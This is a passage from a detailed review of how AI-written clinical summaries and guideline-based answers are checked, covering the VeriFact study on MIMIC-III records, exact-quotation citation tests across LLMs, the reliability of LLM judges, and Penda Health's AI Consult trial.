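The test used the records of 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public collection of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. For each patient, the researchers took the clinician's original summary of the hospital stay and had an LLM write another from the notes. Together, these summaries yielded 13,290 statements.

Three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each statement Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed after searching the patient's notes. They did not know whether a person or an LLM had written the statement. The work took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per label. At that rate, one doctor would need more than an hour to check the 28 claims in a typical AI-written summary. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes an LLM that was much faster than a physician at grading the quality of a record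 summary, taking 22 seconds rather than about ten minutes.

The majority label became the consensus. For the 478 statements on which all three clinicians chose different labels, other clinicians settled the matter. The table shows the best result VeriFact achieved for each type of text:

| Text | Agreement between clinicians | VeriFact's agreement with the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written, single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
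| AI-written, sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Human-written, single claims | 73.3% | 64.9% |
| Human-written, sentences | 66.6% | 66.8% |

The human-written text was harder to check because the people who wrote it had also talked to patients and colleagues and read notes from other wards, while MIMIC-III contains mainly intensive care notes and reports on scans and heart tests. The LLM had only those notes, so nearly everything it wrote had a source that the checker could find.

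The preprint's abstract compares 92.7%, VeriFact's result for sentences, with 88.5%, the clinicians' result for single claims. NEJM AI published the final version of the study in December 2025. A blog post about the journal article, *Verifying Facts in Patient Care Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (2026), gives its main result as 93.2%, again compared with 88.5%. The two versions used slightly different tests. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) released the final version's data as *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, which has 13,070 statements and verdicts from several more LLM judges. The blog post, which is not a very reliable source, attributes the best result to a judge that reasons step by step before it answers, and the released data do include judges of this kind.

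### Why a consensus is easier to match than a colleague

Even the like-for-like figures in the table measure different things. Suppose three clinicians label 100 statements and each makes six mistakes, all on different statements. Any two clinicians disagree on 12 statements, so they agree with each other 88% of the time. But whenever one makes a mistake, the other two outvote her, so each clinician agrees with the consensus 94% of the time.

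VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' consensus on 88.8% of single claims, while clinicians agreed with each other on 88.5%. This comparison makes VeriFact look better than it should, because its score is measured against the consensus. Based on the published figures, an extra clinician whose vote did not count towards the consensus would have agreed with it on roughly 88.5% to 93% of single claims and 85% to 90% of sentences. The figure for single claims would be near 93% if clinicians made mistakes at random, and near 88.5% if they were evenly divided on a few very hard statements and unanimous on the rest. These estimates exclude the few statements that received three different labels.

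VeriFact's result is at the bottom of the range for single claims and above the range for sentences. The preprint's suggestion that the system "exceeds the average clinician's ability" therefore seems justified for sentences but not for claims. If the 93.2% in the blog post is correct and refers to single claims, the final version may match the best one could expect from an extra clinician.

Judging whole sentences gave the better result, but a single verdict can cover several claims. If VeriFact had judged the sentence about septic shock as a whole, one Not Supported verdict would have covered both the vasopressors, which it accepted, and the breathing tube, which it did not. The doctor would have needed to read the reason or the notes to find out which half was wrong. Clinicians also agreed less about sentences, probably because some rejected a sentence for one doubtful detail and others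 let it pass.

### When clinicians doubt a statement

Clinicians agreed much less when at least one of them doubted a statement. Average agreement was 34.0% for AI-written claims that at least one of the three had marked Not Supported, and 31.1% for those that at least one had marked Not Addressed. For AI-written sentences, the corresponding figures were 31.4% and 30.8%.

The agreement figure is an average over pairs of clinicians, so it does not mean that the clinicians agreed on a third of these statements and disagreed on the rest. Three clinicians form three pairs. A unanimous vote counts as 100% agreement, a two-to-one vote counts as 33% because only one pair agrees, and three different labels count as 0%. An average of about a third suggests that most votes were two to one.

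The figure is also lower because the researchers kept only statements with at least one negative vote, which excluded every statement that all the clinicians accepted. Suppose three clinicians review 1,000 statements, of which the record supports 950, and each clinician labels 95% correctly, with mistakes at random. Any two clinicians would agree on about 90% of the full set. At least one clinician would mislabel about 135 of the supported statements, so these would join the 50 unsupported ones in the selected group. All three would agree on only about 43 of these 185 statements, and nearly all the rest would be two-to-one votes. Average agreement between pairs of clinicians in this group would be 49%, even though each clinician labels 95% of the full set correctly.

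The real figure was even lower. One possible reason is that the AI-written summaries contained very few clear errors. If only 10 of the 1,000 statements lacked support, the same clinicians would score 37%. Another possible reason is that two clinicians who both doubt a statement may choose different negative labels, which counts as disagreement.

In either case, unanimous negative verdicts must have been rare, and the consensus is weakest on the statements that a checker needs to catch. A doctor who sees a flag should probably take it as a sign that a careful reader might question the statement, not as proof that it is false. The researchers should treat VeriFact's errors on these statements with some caution, because another three clinicians might have voted the other way.

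### Contradicted, missing or falsely flagged

The two negative verdicts, Not Supported and Not Addressed, call for different responses. The doctor can usually correct a statement that the notes contradict, but one that they don't mention may still be true, so she should ask before deleting it. VeriFact distinguishes these cases poorly. Compared with the clinicians, it chose Not Supported too often and Not Addressed too rarely. With one of its best settings, it marked no AI-written sentences Not Addressed.

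Confusion between the two negative labels matters most for human-written text, where many true statements have no source in the notes. Merging the labels raises VeriFact's best agreement from 64.9% to 79.2% for human-written claims and from 66.8% to 78.5% for human-written sentences. For AI-written text, the gain is half a point or less. Part of the problem is that the definition of Not Supported covers both direct contradictions and statements with only partial support. A display could avoid this by using "The notes conflict with this" only when it can show the conflicting note, and "We found only part of this" when it can't.

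A doctor also needs to know the precision of the flags, meaning the share that are correct. The preprint plots precision in a chart but does not give the figures in its text, and they can't be worked out from the overall agreement. With both negative labels counted as one, VeriFact agreed with the consensus on 89.3% of AI-written claims, which means it was wrong on about three claims in a typical summary of 28. Suppose that two of the 28 claims lack support, and that VeriFact flags one of them along with two supported claims. It agrees with the consensus on 25 of the 28 claims, or 89.3%, but two of its three flags are false and it has missed an unsupported claim. A program that never flagged anything would be wrong on only two claims and score 93%.

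These flag counts are hypothetical, and VeriFact may do better. But they show why a hospital should ask for a checker's precision, and the share of real errors it catches, before buying one with a headline figure above 90%. Two false flags for every true one could cause the same alert fatigue as drug alerts do.

### Evidence that the search missed

The number of retrieved facts affected VeriFact's accuracy more than any other setting. The table below shows its agreement with the consensus when the two negative labels count as one. The judge, the notes and the search method are the same in every row:

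| Facts retrieved | AI-written claims | AI-written sentences | Human-written claims | Human-written sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.1% | 70.9% | 71.4% | 76.5% |
| 10 | 78.2% | 83.7% | 75.2% | 78.0% |
| 25 | 86.0% | 91.7% | 78.8% | 78.3% |
| 50 | 89.3% | 92.1% | 79.0% | 76.7% |

VeriFact misjudged roughly eight claims in a typical AI-written summary when its judge received five facts from the patient's notes, compared with three when it received 50. The notes contained the evidence needed to avoid the five additional errors, but the judge had not received it. Most of these errors were probably false flags, since most AI-written statements did have support. In those cases, a doctor would have seen "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed" beside a true statement, with a reason that accurately described the five facts the judge had received.

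Retrieving more facts made little difference for human-written sentences, because much of their content had never been in this collection of notes. A hospital could use this pattern to investigate its own false flags. If they disappear when the software retrieves more facts, the search had missed the evidence. For flags that remain, the information may be missing from the record, or the judge may be misreading it.

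Agreement also depends on how much of the record is searched. With 50 facts, agreement on AI-written claims was 88.8% when VeriFact searched the whole record and 83.6% when it searched only the current admission. In the apixaban case, the search missed a cardiologist's letter because it covered only this admission's medication orders.

Hospital records are often much larger than the ones in this test, where the typical patient had 25 notes of about 375 words each. A patient with a long illness may have hundreds of notes, and 50 facts would then cover a much smaller part of the record. Accuracy on claims was still rising at 50 facts, the most the researchers' hardware allowed. According to the blog post on the journal version, the best results came with 100 facts, but smaller models became less accurate when given too many.

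Repeated text makes this problem worse. Clinicians often copy old notes into new ones, so the same fact may appear many times. VeriFact removes exact duplicates, but near-duplicates, such as the two about the breathing tube, each take up a place in the search results. A flag that reports missing evidence should therefore show the closest passages the software found, as well as what it searched. A doctor who knows the patient may recognise from these passages that the search went wrong.

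### What the checker cannot see

VeriFact checks only what a summary contains. If the draft had left out apixaban, there would have been no statement about it to check, and the summary could still have scored 100% Supported. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* separates errors of omission, where a summary leaves out vital information, from errors of commission, where it contradicts the record or invents something. It also points out that expert review is the best way to find either kind but is too slow and expensive for routine use. A checker could look for omissions by testing whether the summary includes each important fact in the record, but someone would first have to decide which facts were important.

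The judge can also only check a summary against what the record contains, even if the record is wrong or incomplete. If an early note gives the wrong diagnosis and a later one corrects it, the software may retrieve the early note and use it to support the same mistake in the summary. When a patient is new to a hospital, the record is nearly empty, so the software marks much of a correct summary Not Addressed.

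The checker can also flag doctors' corrections. Suppose the discharging doctor adds that the patient lives alone and can't manage the stairs, which she learned at the bedside. This may be the most useful line in the summary, but the checker will flag it because nobody has recorded it elsewhere. Chung and colleagues expect agreement on claims to fall from 88.8% towards 79.2% as people edit AI drafts. Running the checker before the doctor edits would avoid many of these flags, but it would miss any mistakes she adds.

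Splitting a summary into separate claims can create errors that were not in the summary. One AI-written summary listed several tests, including an ultrasound scan of the heart, and then several conditions the tests had not found, including an infection around the eye. The LLM turned this into the claim that the heart scan showed no eye infection, which a heart scan can't detect. A doctor who saw a flag on that claim would look for it in the summary and not find it. Displaying the original sentence beside each claim would at least let her see what had happened.

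In the preprint's test, one LLM, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the summaries, extracted the claims and judged them. If it misinterpreted an abbreviation when writing a summary, it might well do so again when judging and label the mistake Supported. The journal version tested other judges, which reduces this concern. The agreement figures in both versions don't measure whether doctors find more errors with VeriFact's flags, and the experiments on automation bias are a reason not to assume that the flags help.

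### Database queries and other ways to split notes

*Dossier fact checking in electronic health records while preserving patient privacy* describes DOSSIER, a system that turns a claim into a query in SQL, the standard language for searching databases. Software first picks out the medical terms in the claim. An LLM then writes the query using these terms and a description of how the database is organised. It never receives the patient's records. For example, the claim "The patient received apixaban" might become a search of the medication table for apixaban under that patient's number. The system also draws on a store of general medical knowledge.

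The query returns database rows, which a doctor can scan even if she can't read SQL. An engineer can rerun the query and see exactly what it searched, so an empty result has a definite meaning, such as no apixaban in the medication table between two dates. The LLM can still write the wrong query, perhaps by searching for orders when the claim is about doses given. Such a query also can't find information that appears only in the text of a note, such as the reason for a breathing tube. The two approaches could work well together, with queries checking claims about drugs and test results and a system like VeriFact checking the rest.

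FactEHR is a public dataset for testing how well LLMs split clinical notes into individual facts, a step VeriFact relies on. LLMs split 2,168 notes of four types from three hospital systems, producing 987,266 pairs of texts for testing whether one follows from the other. The models differed widely. Gemini's facts were highly relevant and correct, while Llama-3 produced fewer facts and was less consistent. VeriFact used a later Llama model to extract claims from the record. If such a model drops a fact from a note, no later search of the extracted claims can find it, and the judge will mark it as missing from the record.

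### AI-written notes as evidence

The notes in VeriFact's test date from 2001 to 2012, so none were written by an LLM. Records increasingly contain text that an LLM drafted and a doctor signed. If that text contains a mistake, a later summary that repeats it can appear to be supported by the record.

Suppose the doctor overlooks the flag about the breathing tube and signs the summary. The claim that septic shock led to the intubation is now in the record under her name. A year later, the man returns to hospital, and an LLM drafts a new summary that repeats the claim as part of his history. VeriFact searches the whole record, finds last year's summary and marks the claim Supported. The search may also find the nurse's note, but last year's summary may rank higher because its wording is probably closer to the new summary's. If a doctor signs the new summary as well, the next search will find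 two documents that look like independent sources because they have different dates and perhaps different signatures, even though both stem from the same mistake.

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, measured how often one model's additions pass into another model's summary. They took 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III and had an LLM rephrase a passage in a note. In a second version, the LLM also added a diagnosis that was not in the record and described it as possible or not ruled out. Other LLMs then summarised the whole stay from each version.

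The main model repeated the added diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was not. Across five other models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for diagnoses that often accompany the main illness and from 2.5% to 23.9% for those that do not. The two models rated most accurate repeated the additions most often. Summaries that repeated the diagnosis nearly always kept it as a possibility and almost never stated it as confirmed.

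These models had mostly followed their instructions to write only from the notes and to keep any uncertainty. A checker that treated the notes as correct would presumably have marked the repeated diagnosis Supported. Ordinary quality measures did not detect the problem either, because the scores for whole summaries hardly changed.

A doctor on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and considered 14 of the additions truly unsupported. Seven of these had carried over into the later summary, and the doctor judged that five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The researchers had deliberately chosen pairs so that about half contained a repeated diagnosis, so seven out of 14 does not estimate how often additions carry over. The additions also mostly used formal diagnosis names from billing codes, which doctors seldom write in full.

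AI-written notes can do some harm even when they don't add a diagnosis. Liu and colleagues inserted AI summaries of earlier notes into the record until they made up as much as half of it. Compared with the same amount of copied human text, this lowered the accuracy ratings of later summaries by 0.47 points on a five-point scale. When the AI summaries made up a quarter of the record, the share of claims that matched the clinician's own summary fell by 3.7 percentage points. These effects are modest, about half the size of the usual variation when a model summarises the same record twice. Rewording the copied human notes with an LLM had almost no effect, so the problem seems to be the content of the AI summaries rather than their style.

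The experiment covered only one round of copying, and the researchers created the AI text themselves, so the rates in real hospitals may be higher or lower. It also did not include a checker like VeriFact. But VeriFact gives the note type, author type and time for each fact, none of which would reveal that an LLM had drafted the text.

Hospitals could exclude AI-drafted summaries from the evidence, but they would then lose anything a doctor had added from her own knowledge. It would be better to record each sentence's origin. A sentence an LLM drew from a nurse's note would link to that note, and a sentence the doctor typed would carry her name. For the claim about the breathing tube, the checker could follow the link from last year's summary to the nurse's note, where the doctor would read that staff had intubated the man for a procedure.

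## Quoting guidelines word for word to support an answer

A patient's record may show that she takes apixaban, but not whether she should. To decide, her doctor may consult a clinical guideline, in which a professional society sets out recommended care, or ask an LLM that answers questions from guidelines. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that US physicians send AI tools tens of millions of clinical requests a month. Many such tools cite documents in their answers, but the doctor still has to find the right passage and decide whether it supports the answer.

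### Citations that lead to a whole document

The American Heart Association's 2025 guideline on high blood pressure is 105 journal pages long, and its 2026 cholesterol guideline is 123. If an LLM advises a target below 130/80 for most adults and cites the blood pressure guideline, a doctor who wants to check this has to open the guideline, search for "130/80", and read around each match until she finds one that applies to her patient. The students in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment spent about eight seconds per drug on their reference work when they were busy, which would be too little time for this kind of search.

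Suppose the answer displays the guideline sentence it relies on: "The overarching blood pressure treatment goal is <130/80 mm Hg for all adults." The clinician can compare the two in a few seconds. She may notice that the answer has "most adults" where the guideline has "all adults", a difference she would probably miss if the two were in separate windows. This pair comes from the sample answer that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the models they tested in *Verifiable by Construction*.

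*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three things a reader needs to know: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the decision at hand. At best, an ordinary citation helps the reader check that the source exists.

SourceCheckup, a program that Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues published in 2025, measured how often LLMs fail on the first two. It generates medical questions like the ones people post in online forums, collects an LLM's answers and web sources, splits each answer into statements, and has another LLM check each statement against its sources. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that the researchers tested five leading models on 1,200 questions, which produced more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Four of the five models invented a significant share of their sources.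 According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, at least half of the models' answers lacked full support from their sources.

All five models were available before the article appeared in 2025, so these figures do not describe the models of late 2026. They also sound worse than they are, because one unsupported statement fails the whole answer. If each of an answer's ten statements has a 93% chance of being supported, the answer has only a 48% chance of passing.

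Well before LLMs existed, about one in four citations in medical journals misrepresented the source, according to earlier research cited in *Teaching the Atomic Sentence Method for Source-Verified, AI-Assisted Literature Synthesis*. The problem has continued in systems that search the medical literature before they answer. In *VERICITE*, Ma, Chu and Fuhr (2026) had four LLMs answer biomedical questions from research abstracts, then checked each citation with a smaller model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Only a minority of the cited claims followed from their source.

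### How Zhang and colleagues tested exact quotations

*Verifiable by Construction*, released in September 2026, tests whether LLMs can do this part of the reader's work. The researchers, at Johns Hopkins University, used four American guidelines: two on blood pressure and cholesterol, one on preventing heart disease, and one on diabetes. They had an LLM write three questions from each of 74 subsections, 222 in total. Of each three, one asks for a fact, one describes an invented patient, and one asks how to discuss the advice with a patient. One question asks how to classify a blood pressure of 145/90 in a 62-year-old man with obesity and diabetes.

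For each question, an LLM chose the relevant guideline sections, about four on average. The researchers gave all 14 models the same sections, so differences in the results come from how the models wrote and quoted, not how well they searched. Each model had to answer in two or three short sentences and follow every claim with a short passage copied exactly from one of the sections.

An LLM then picked out the sentences that made a checkable clinical claim. Each of these claims went through three checks:

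1. Software checked whether a citation followed the claim.
2. Software checked whether the quotation appeared in the cited section.
3. An LLM judge decided whether the quotation supported the claim fully, partly or not at all, or contradicted it.

The judge saw the question, the claim and the quotations, but not the rest of the guideline, because a doctor reading the answer would see only those. The main result is the certified claim rate:

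certified claim rate = claims that exact quotations fully support / all claims

A claim without a citation counts as a failure, so a model can't raise its rate by providing quotations only for its easiest claims. The table shows seven of the 14 models. All figures except those in the first column are percentages of each model's claims, and the last column adds claims for which a second search found better quotations.

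| Model | Claims | Exact quotation | At least partly supported | Fully supported (certified) | After second search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 568 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| gpt-5.4 | 536 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 612 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| claude-opus-5 | 658 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| kimi-k3 | 661 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 345 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
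| gpt-4.1-mini | 570 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

The two smallest models in the table mostly failed at the first two steps. For example, gpt-4.1-mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, where a reader can't match them to claims, and a third of its quotations were not in the cited section. The larger models nearly always quoted accurately, but several quoted too little.

### Missing support and badly chosen quotations

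Anthropic's claude-opus-5 made 658 claims and attached an exact quotation to 645 of them (98.0%). The judge found that the quotations fully supported 244 claims (37.1% of all 658), partly supported 399 and did not support two. No quotation contradicted its claim.

Of the 399 partly supported claims, 345 contained something that was missing from the quotation. The researchers had an LLM look for the missing support in the same guideline sections the model had read, and used software to confirm that each new passage appeared there. The search succeeded for 316 claims, which brings the total to 244 + 316 = 560 of 658, or 85.1%.

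OpenAI's gpt-5.4 fully supported 405 of its 536 claims (75.6%) at first, and the search found support for 92 more, raising the total to 92.7%. The search narrowed the gap between the two models from 38.5 percentage points to 7.6. Most of the advice from claude-opus-5 that seemed unsupported did have support in the text the model had just read, but the model had quoted the wrong part or too little of it.

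A doctor can't see this difference on the screen, because in both cases she reads a claim beside a quotation that covers only part of it. She would be wrong to conclude that the rest is false, just as she would be wrong to delete apixaban because a search found no order for it. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) provides some evidence on how often that conclusion would mislead her. When GPT-4o cited an irrelevant passage, 95.2% of its statements were still factual, compared with 97.1% when the passage was relevant. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 85.3% and 94.0%. An irrelevant citation was therefore a weak warning sign for GPT-4o and a more useful one for Llama, whose error rate more than doubled.

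The second search left 98 of claude-opus-5's claims without full support. Thirteen had no exact quotation, two had an irrelevant one, and 29 included a detail that the search could not find. The other 54 went further than their quotation, for example by turning a cautious recommendation into a firm one. The researchers did not search for better evidence for those 54. A hospital would want its software to run such a search before the doctor sees the answer, so that she could focus on the few claims that still lacked support.

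claude-opus-5 scored low partly because it writes long claims, which need more support. More than half of its quoted claims were at least 35 words long, compared with 29% for gpt-5.4. But it also did worse on claims of similar length. Its quotations were sufficient for 59.3% of claims under 25 words, compared with 81.0% for gpt-5.4. If claude-opus-5 had written the same mix of short and long claims as gpt-5.4, the share of its quoted claims with sufficient quotations would have risen from about 38% to 45%, still far below gpt-5.4's 77%.

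The instructions also contributed, because they asked for a "SHORT" passage. When the researchers asked instead for a passage supporting "EVERY point the claim makes", the certified claim rate rose to 54.0% for claude-opus-5 and 88.2% for gpt-5.4. Some of that gain may be chance, since claude-opus-5 scored 37.1%, 43.4% and 43.2% in three runs with the original instructions, and the published comparison uses the first. Quotations also became about 27% longer on average, so readers would have more to read.

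### Four ways a quotation can fall short

Zhang and colleagues sort the shortfalls into four types. The examples here are invented, and the last column counts the shortfalls among claude-opus-5's 401 partly supported or unsupported claims.

| Type | Guideline | Claim | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | "Offer drug A." | Offer 20 mg of drug A daily. | 347 |
| Strength inflation | "It is reasonable to offer drug A." | Patients should take drug A. | 40 |
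| Scope inflation | "Offer drug A to adults with diabetes." | Offer drug A to adults. | 9 |
| Causal upgrade | "Poor sleep is associated with high blood pressure." | Poor sleep causes high blood pressure. | 5 |

In a real example of an unsupported addition, claude-opus-5 advised telling a woman about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. The quotation supported the dose and purpose but did not include the 12th week, which the doctor would have to look up before following the advice. In another example, glm-5.2 gave dose ranges for two statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs), but its quotation named the drugs without the doses.

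Additions are by far the most common type, but they are fairly easy to notice because a number or date in the claim is missing from the quotation. A change from "reasonable" to "should" is easier to overlook and can matter more, since guideline writers use such words to indicate how good the evidence is and how much room the doctor has to decide otherwise.

The aspirin quotation also starts at "should be counseled", so the reader can't see which women the guideline means. The judge was told not to penalise a claim for leaving out a condition already in the question. This is fair to the model, which was answering a question about a particular patient. But a doctor checking whether the advice applies to her patient needs the part of the sentence that the model cut off.

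### What software can check with certainty

Ordinary software can check whether a quotation exists, without any AI, by searching the cited section for the quoted characters. Anyone with the same text can repeat the check and get the same result. A hospital could therefore block every invented quotation before it reached a doctor. This would have removed about 31% of claude-haiku-4.5's quotations and none of claude-opus-5's.

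The researchers allowed two kinds of inexact match. The first ignores differences in capital letters, spacing, dashes, quotation marks and the guideline's own reference numbers. This seems harmless, and without it the software would reject many good quotations. The second allows an ellipsis if the pieces on either side appear in the section in the same order. This is riskier because a model could join the start of one recommendation to the end of another. Most models rarely used ellipses, so a hospital could ban them without rejecting many quotations.

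Even an exact match can mislead. Suppose a guideline contains the sentence "Drug A is not recommended for patients with kidney failure." The quotation "recommended for patients with kidney failure" would pass the exact-match check, because those words appear in the guideline. The LLM judge would probably pass it too, because it is given only the quotation, which leaves out "not." Requiring whole sentences would prevent this error. Showing the sentences before and after would also help with exceptions, which guideline writers often put in a separate sentence.

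Another way to prevent misquotation is to have software other than the LLM copy the text. Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, describe a system that uses patients' notes to answer questions. A model marks the relevant sentences, an LLM then drafts a template for the answer, and the system inserts the marked sentences into the template word for word. The answer can't misquote the notes, but it can still leave out a sentence that would have changed the doctor's mind.

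A text search can't establish whether a quotation is sufficient to support an answer. That requires understanding both texts and knowing, for example, that "high-intensity" has a defined meaning for statins. In the study, the LLM judge decided this. Only the percentages for exact quotations in the results table don't depend on its decisions, so they are considerably more certain than the rest.

### How far to trust the judge

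Two of the study's authors labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotations without seeing the judge's verdicts. One agreed with the judge on 91.4% of the pairs and the other on 88.6%, and they agreed with each other on 91.4%. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.81 and 0.86 for all three comparisons. Each comparison is between two individual raters, which avoids the problem with VeriFact's results, where the checker was scored against a consensus.

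The judge seems slightly too strict, because in most disagreements it gave a lower rating than the people did. Both people accepted all 30 pairs the judge had called fully supported, but of the 30 it had called partly supported, one person considered four fully supported and the other five. If the judge was equally strict with all of claude-opus-5's claims, the model's true certified claim rate would be about 45% to 47%, and gpt-5.4's would be about 79%. These are rough estimates from a very small sample, but the gap between the models is too large for the judge's strictness to explain.

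Two other LLM judges ranked the models similarly but differed in the share of claims they rated fully supported. Among claims with an exact quotation, grok-4.3 rated 29.6% of claude-opus-5's and 64.1% of gpt-5.4's as fully supported, compared with 37.8% and 76.9% for the original judge. A hospital that wanted, say, 80% of claims certified would therefore also have to specify which judge to use.

The original judge, deepseek-v4-flash, also chose the guideline sections, identified the claims, ran the second search and was one of the 14 models tested. The researchers found no sign that it favoured its own answers. But people checked only its verdicts on quotations, not the passages it found in the second search. Software confirmed that those passages existed, but deepseek-v4-flash alone judged them sufficient, so the 85.1% figure is less certain than the 37.1% figure.

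An LLM judge that does well on this narrow task may do badly on a broader one. Feng and colleagues had physicians and LLMs compare the same pairs of answers to clinical questions. The LLMs generally picked the same overall winner as the physicians but ranked the other AI tools quite differently, and GPT-5.5 tended to prefer its own answers.

### Whether quotations save time

Zhang and colleagues designed their quotations for busy clinicians, but no clinician used the system in the study, and nobody timed how long it took to check a claim. The certified claim rate measures whether a reader could verify a claim from the quotation alone, not whether clinicians would do so or how long they would take. The questions also favoured the models, because an LLM wrote each one from a passage that contained the answer. Real questions often have no answer in the guideline, and a model then has to report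 this instead of presenting a loosely related quotation as support. Two clinical professionals reviewed an earlier set of 135 questions and found nearly all of them reasonable, but the questions may still not be typical of those clinicians ask.

Asking physicians which answers are easy to check is a poor substitute for timing how long they take to check them. Feng and colleagues asked 149 US physicians to compare pairs of answers on five qualities, one of which was "Which answer is easier to verify?" On this question, the physicians agreed hardly more often than chance would predict (kappa 0.09, compared with 0.23 to 0.38 for the other four qualities). This may be because they saw the answers without citations in the main analysis. They preferred the answers of OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool, on all five qualities, but the company recruited the physicians and collected the data.

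*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) includes a more useful method. To complete its evaluation form, a rater chooses one factual claim, tries to verify it in PubMed (the main index of medical research), and records the result and how many seconds it took. Researchers could use the same form in a trial to compare answers that contain quotations with answers that contain ordinary citations.

Experiments outside medicine suggest that the effort saved varies widely. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) compared two ways of showing evidence for a factual claim. When readers got sentences one at a time, with the most useful first, they judged 94% of claims correctly after reading an average of 2.5 sentences. When they got a selected set instead, they judged 74% correctly after 3.9 sentences. In *HANSEL* (2026), people checked an AI's web research faster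 when the evidence was beside the answer. But that comparison includes only cases in which they reached the right answer, so it excludes any in which the evidence misled them. *PageGuide* (2026), a browser extension that highlights evidence on web pages, cut average checking time only from 73 to 67 seconds and made almost no difference when the AI's answer was wrong.

Quotations chosen to support an answer may not help readers notice when it is wrong. In *ETRACER*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 30 people recruited online decide whether they would include sentences from AI answers as written. Some of the sentences conflicted with part of the source text. Participants correctly rejected these 27.9% of the time when they had the source with no highlights, and 23.4% when the software highlighted only the supporting passages. The difference could easily be chance, but there was no sign of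 a benefit. When the software also highlighted the conflicting passages in red, the figure rose to 51.9%.

People had chosen these highlights by hand, so real software would make more mistakes. Even with perfect highlights, participants missed nearly half of the conflicts. Still, the result shows a weakness in the certified claim rate. A model can score 100% by finding a supporting sentence for every claim, even if the next paragraph of the guideline contains an exception. Zhang and colleagues' judge could detect a contradiction only if the model had quoted the contradictory passage, which is presumably one reason it found so few. A better test would have a second model search for the strongest passage against each claim and show it beside the supporting one.

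### From answers to alerts that cite a guideline

An alert that cites a guideline depends on two claims, one about the guideline and one about the patient. Suppose a hospital's software suggests a statin for a 58-year-old man with diabetes, because the guideline recommends one for people with diabetes aged 40 to 75. A quotation can support the recommendation, but the patient record has to show that he has diabetes, isn't already taking a statin, and has never had a bad reaction to one. The last two remain uncertain even if the record mentions no statin or reaction, because it may be incomplete.

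The display should therefore match each condition in the quotation to an item in the record:

| Guideline condition | Patient record |
|---|---|
| Aged 40 to 75 | 58 |
| Diabetes | Diagnosis recorded 2021; HbA1c 7.9%, 3 March |
| Not already taking a statin | None found in this hospital's medication list; pharmacy records not searched |
| No earlier reaction to a statin | None found in allergy list; old letters not searched |

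A doctor could check the first two rows at a glance and ask the patient about the others. If she saw only the quotation, she might accept the alert because the guideline is authoritative, without noticing that the software had not searched his pharmacy records. Most of Darla and colleagues' interviewees wanted a link to research, but that would also support only the general recommendation.

Alerts are easier to support than answers in one respect, because people can review their quotations in advance. An LLM writes a new answer to every question, but an alert based on a guideline uses the same recommendation for thousands of patients. A pharmacist and a specialist could choose the quotation once, check that it covers the whole recommendation, and add any exceptions. They would have time to make the difficult judgement about whether the quotation is sufficient, and the software would only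 have to fill in the patient's details.

LLMs could still help to prepare such alerts. *Rethinking Guideline Delivery in Nephrology* reports that they can extract a guideline's criteria for who should receive a treatment and turn them into structured rules. *Guideline-Incorporated Large Language Model-Driven Evaluation of Medical Records Using MedCheckLLM* describes a system that compares patient records with a guideline written as a checklist, so a reader can check each item separately. Medical experts choose the guideline, because the LLM was not good enough at suggesting one. When an LLM drafts the rules, a reviewer should look especially for any that are stronger or broader than the guideline, because replacing "may" with "should" in a rule would affect every patient who met the criteria, not just the one patient an answer is about.

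Exact quotations would also make alerts easier to keep up to date. When a society publishes a new edition of a guideline, software can search it for every quotation the hospital's alerts use and list those that have changed or disappeared, so that someone can review the affected alerts. This would miss some changes, because a sentence can stay the same while a new exception appears elsewhere, or a different guideline can replace the advice. Zhang and colleagues' collection includes a 2019 guideline on preventing heart disease alongside the 2026 guideline on cholesterol. If the two differ on statins, a quotation from the older one would still pass every check in the study, so the alert should also show the guideline's date.

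## An AI that reviews the clinician's decisions during the visit

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built AI Consult using OpenAI's GPT-4o. During the visit, the tool may flag a missing vital sign, a test nobody ordered, a diagnosis or a prescription, and it gives a written reason each time. A pharmacist and a specialist can approve a guideline alert before any clinician sees it, but they can't do this for AI Consult because the LLM writes each alert in response to what the clinician has just typed.

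The strongest evidence on AI Consult comes from a randomised trial of 9,691 patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and made better diagnoses and treatment plans, but their patients did not have significantly better outcomes.

### When the alerts appear

Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who study for three years, complete a one-year internship, and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes the first version of AI Consult, from early 2024, in which the officers had to press a button and choose one of four prompts. They used it in only about 60% of visits.

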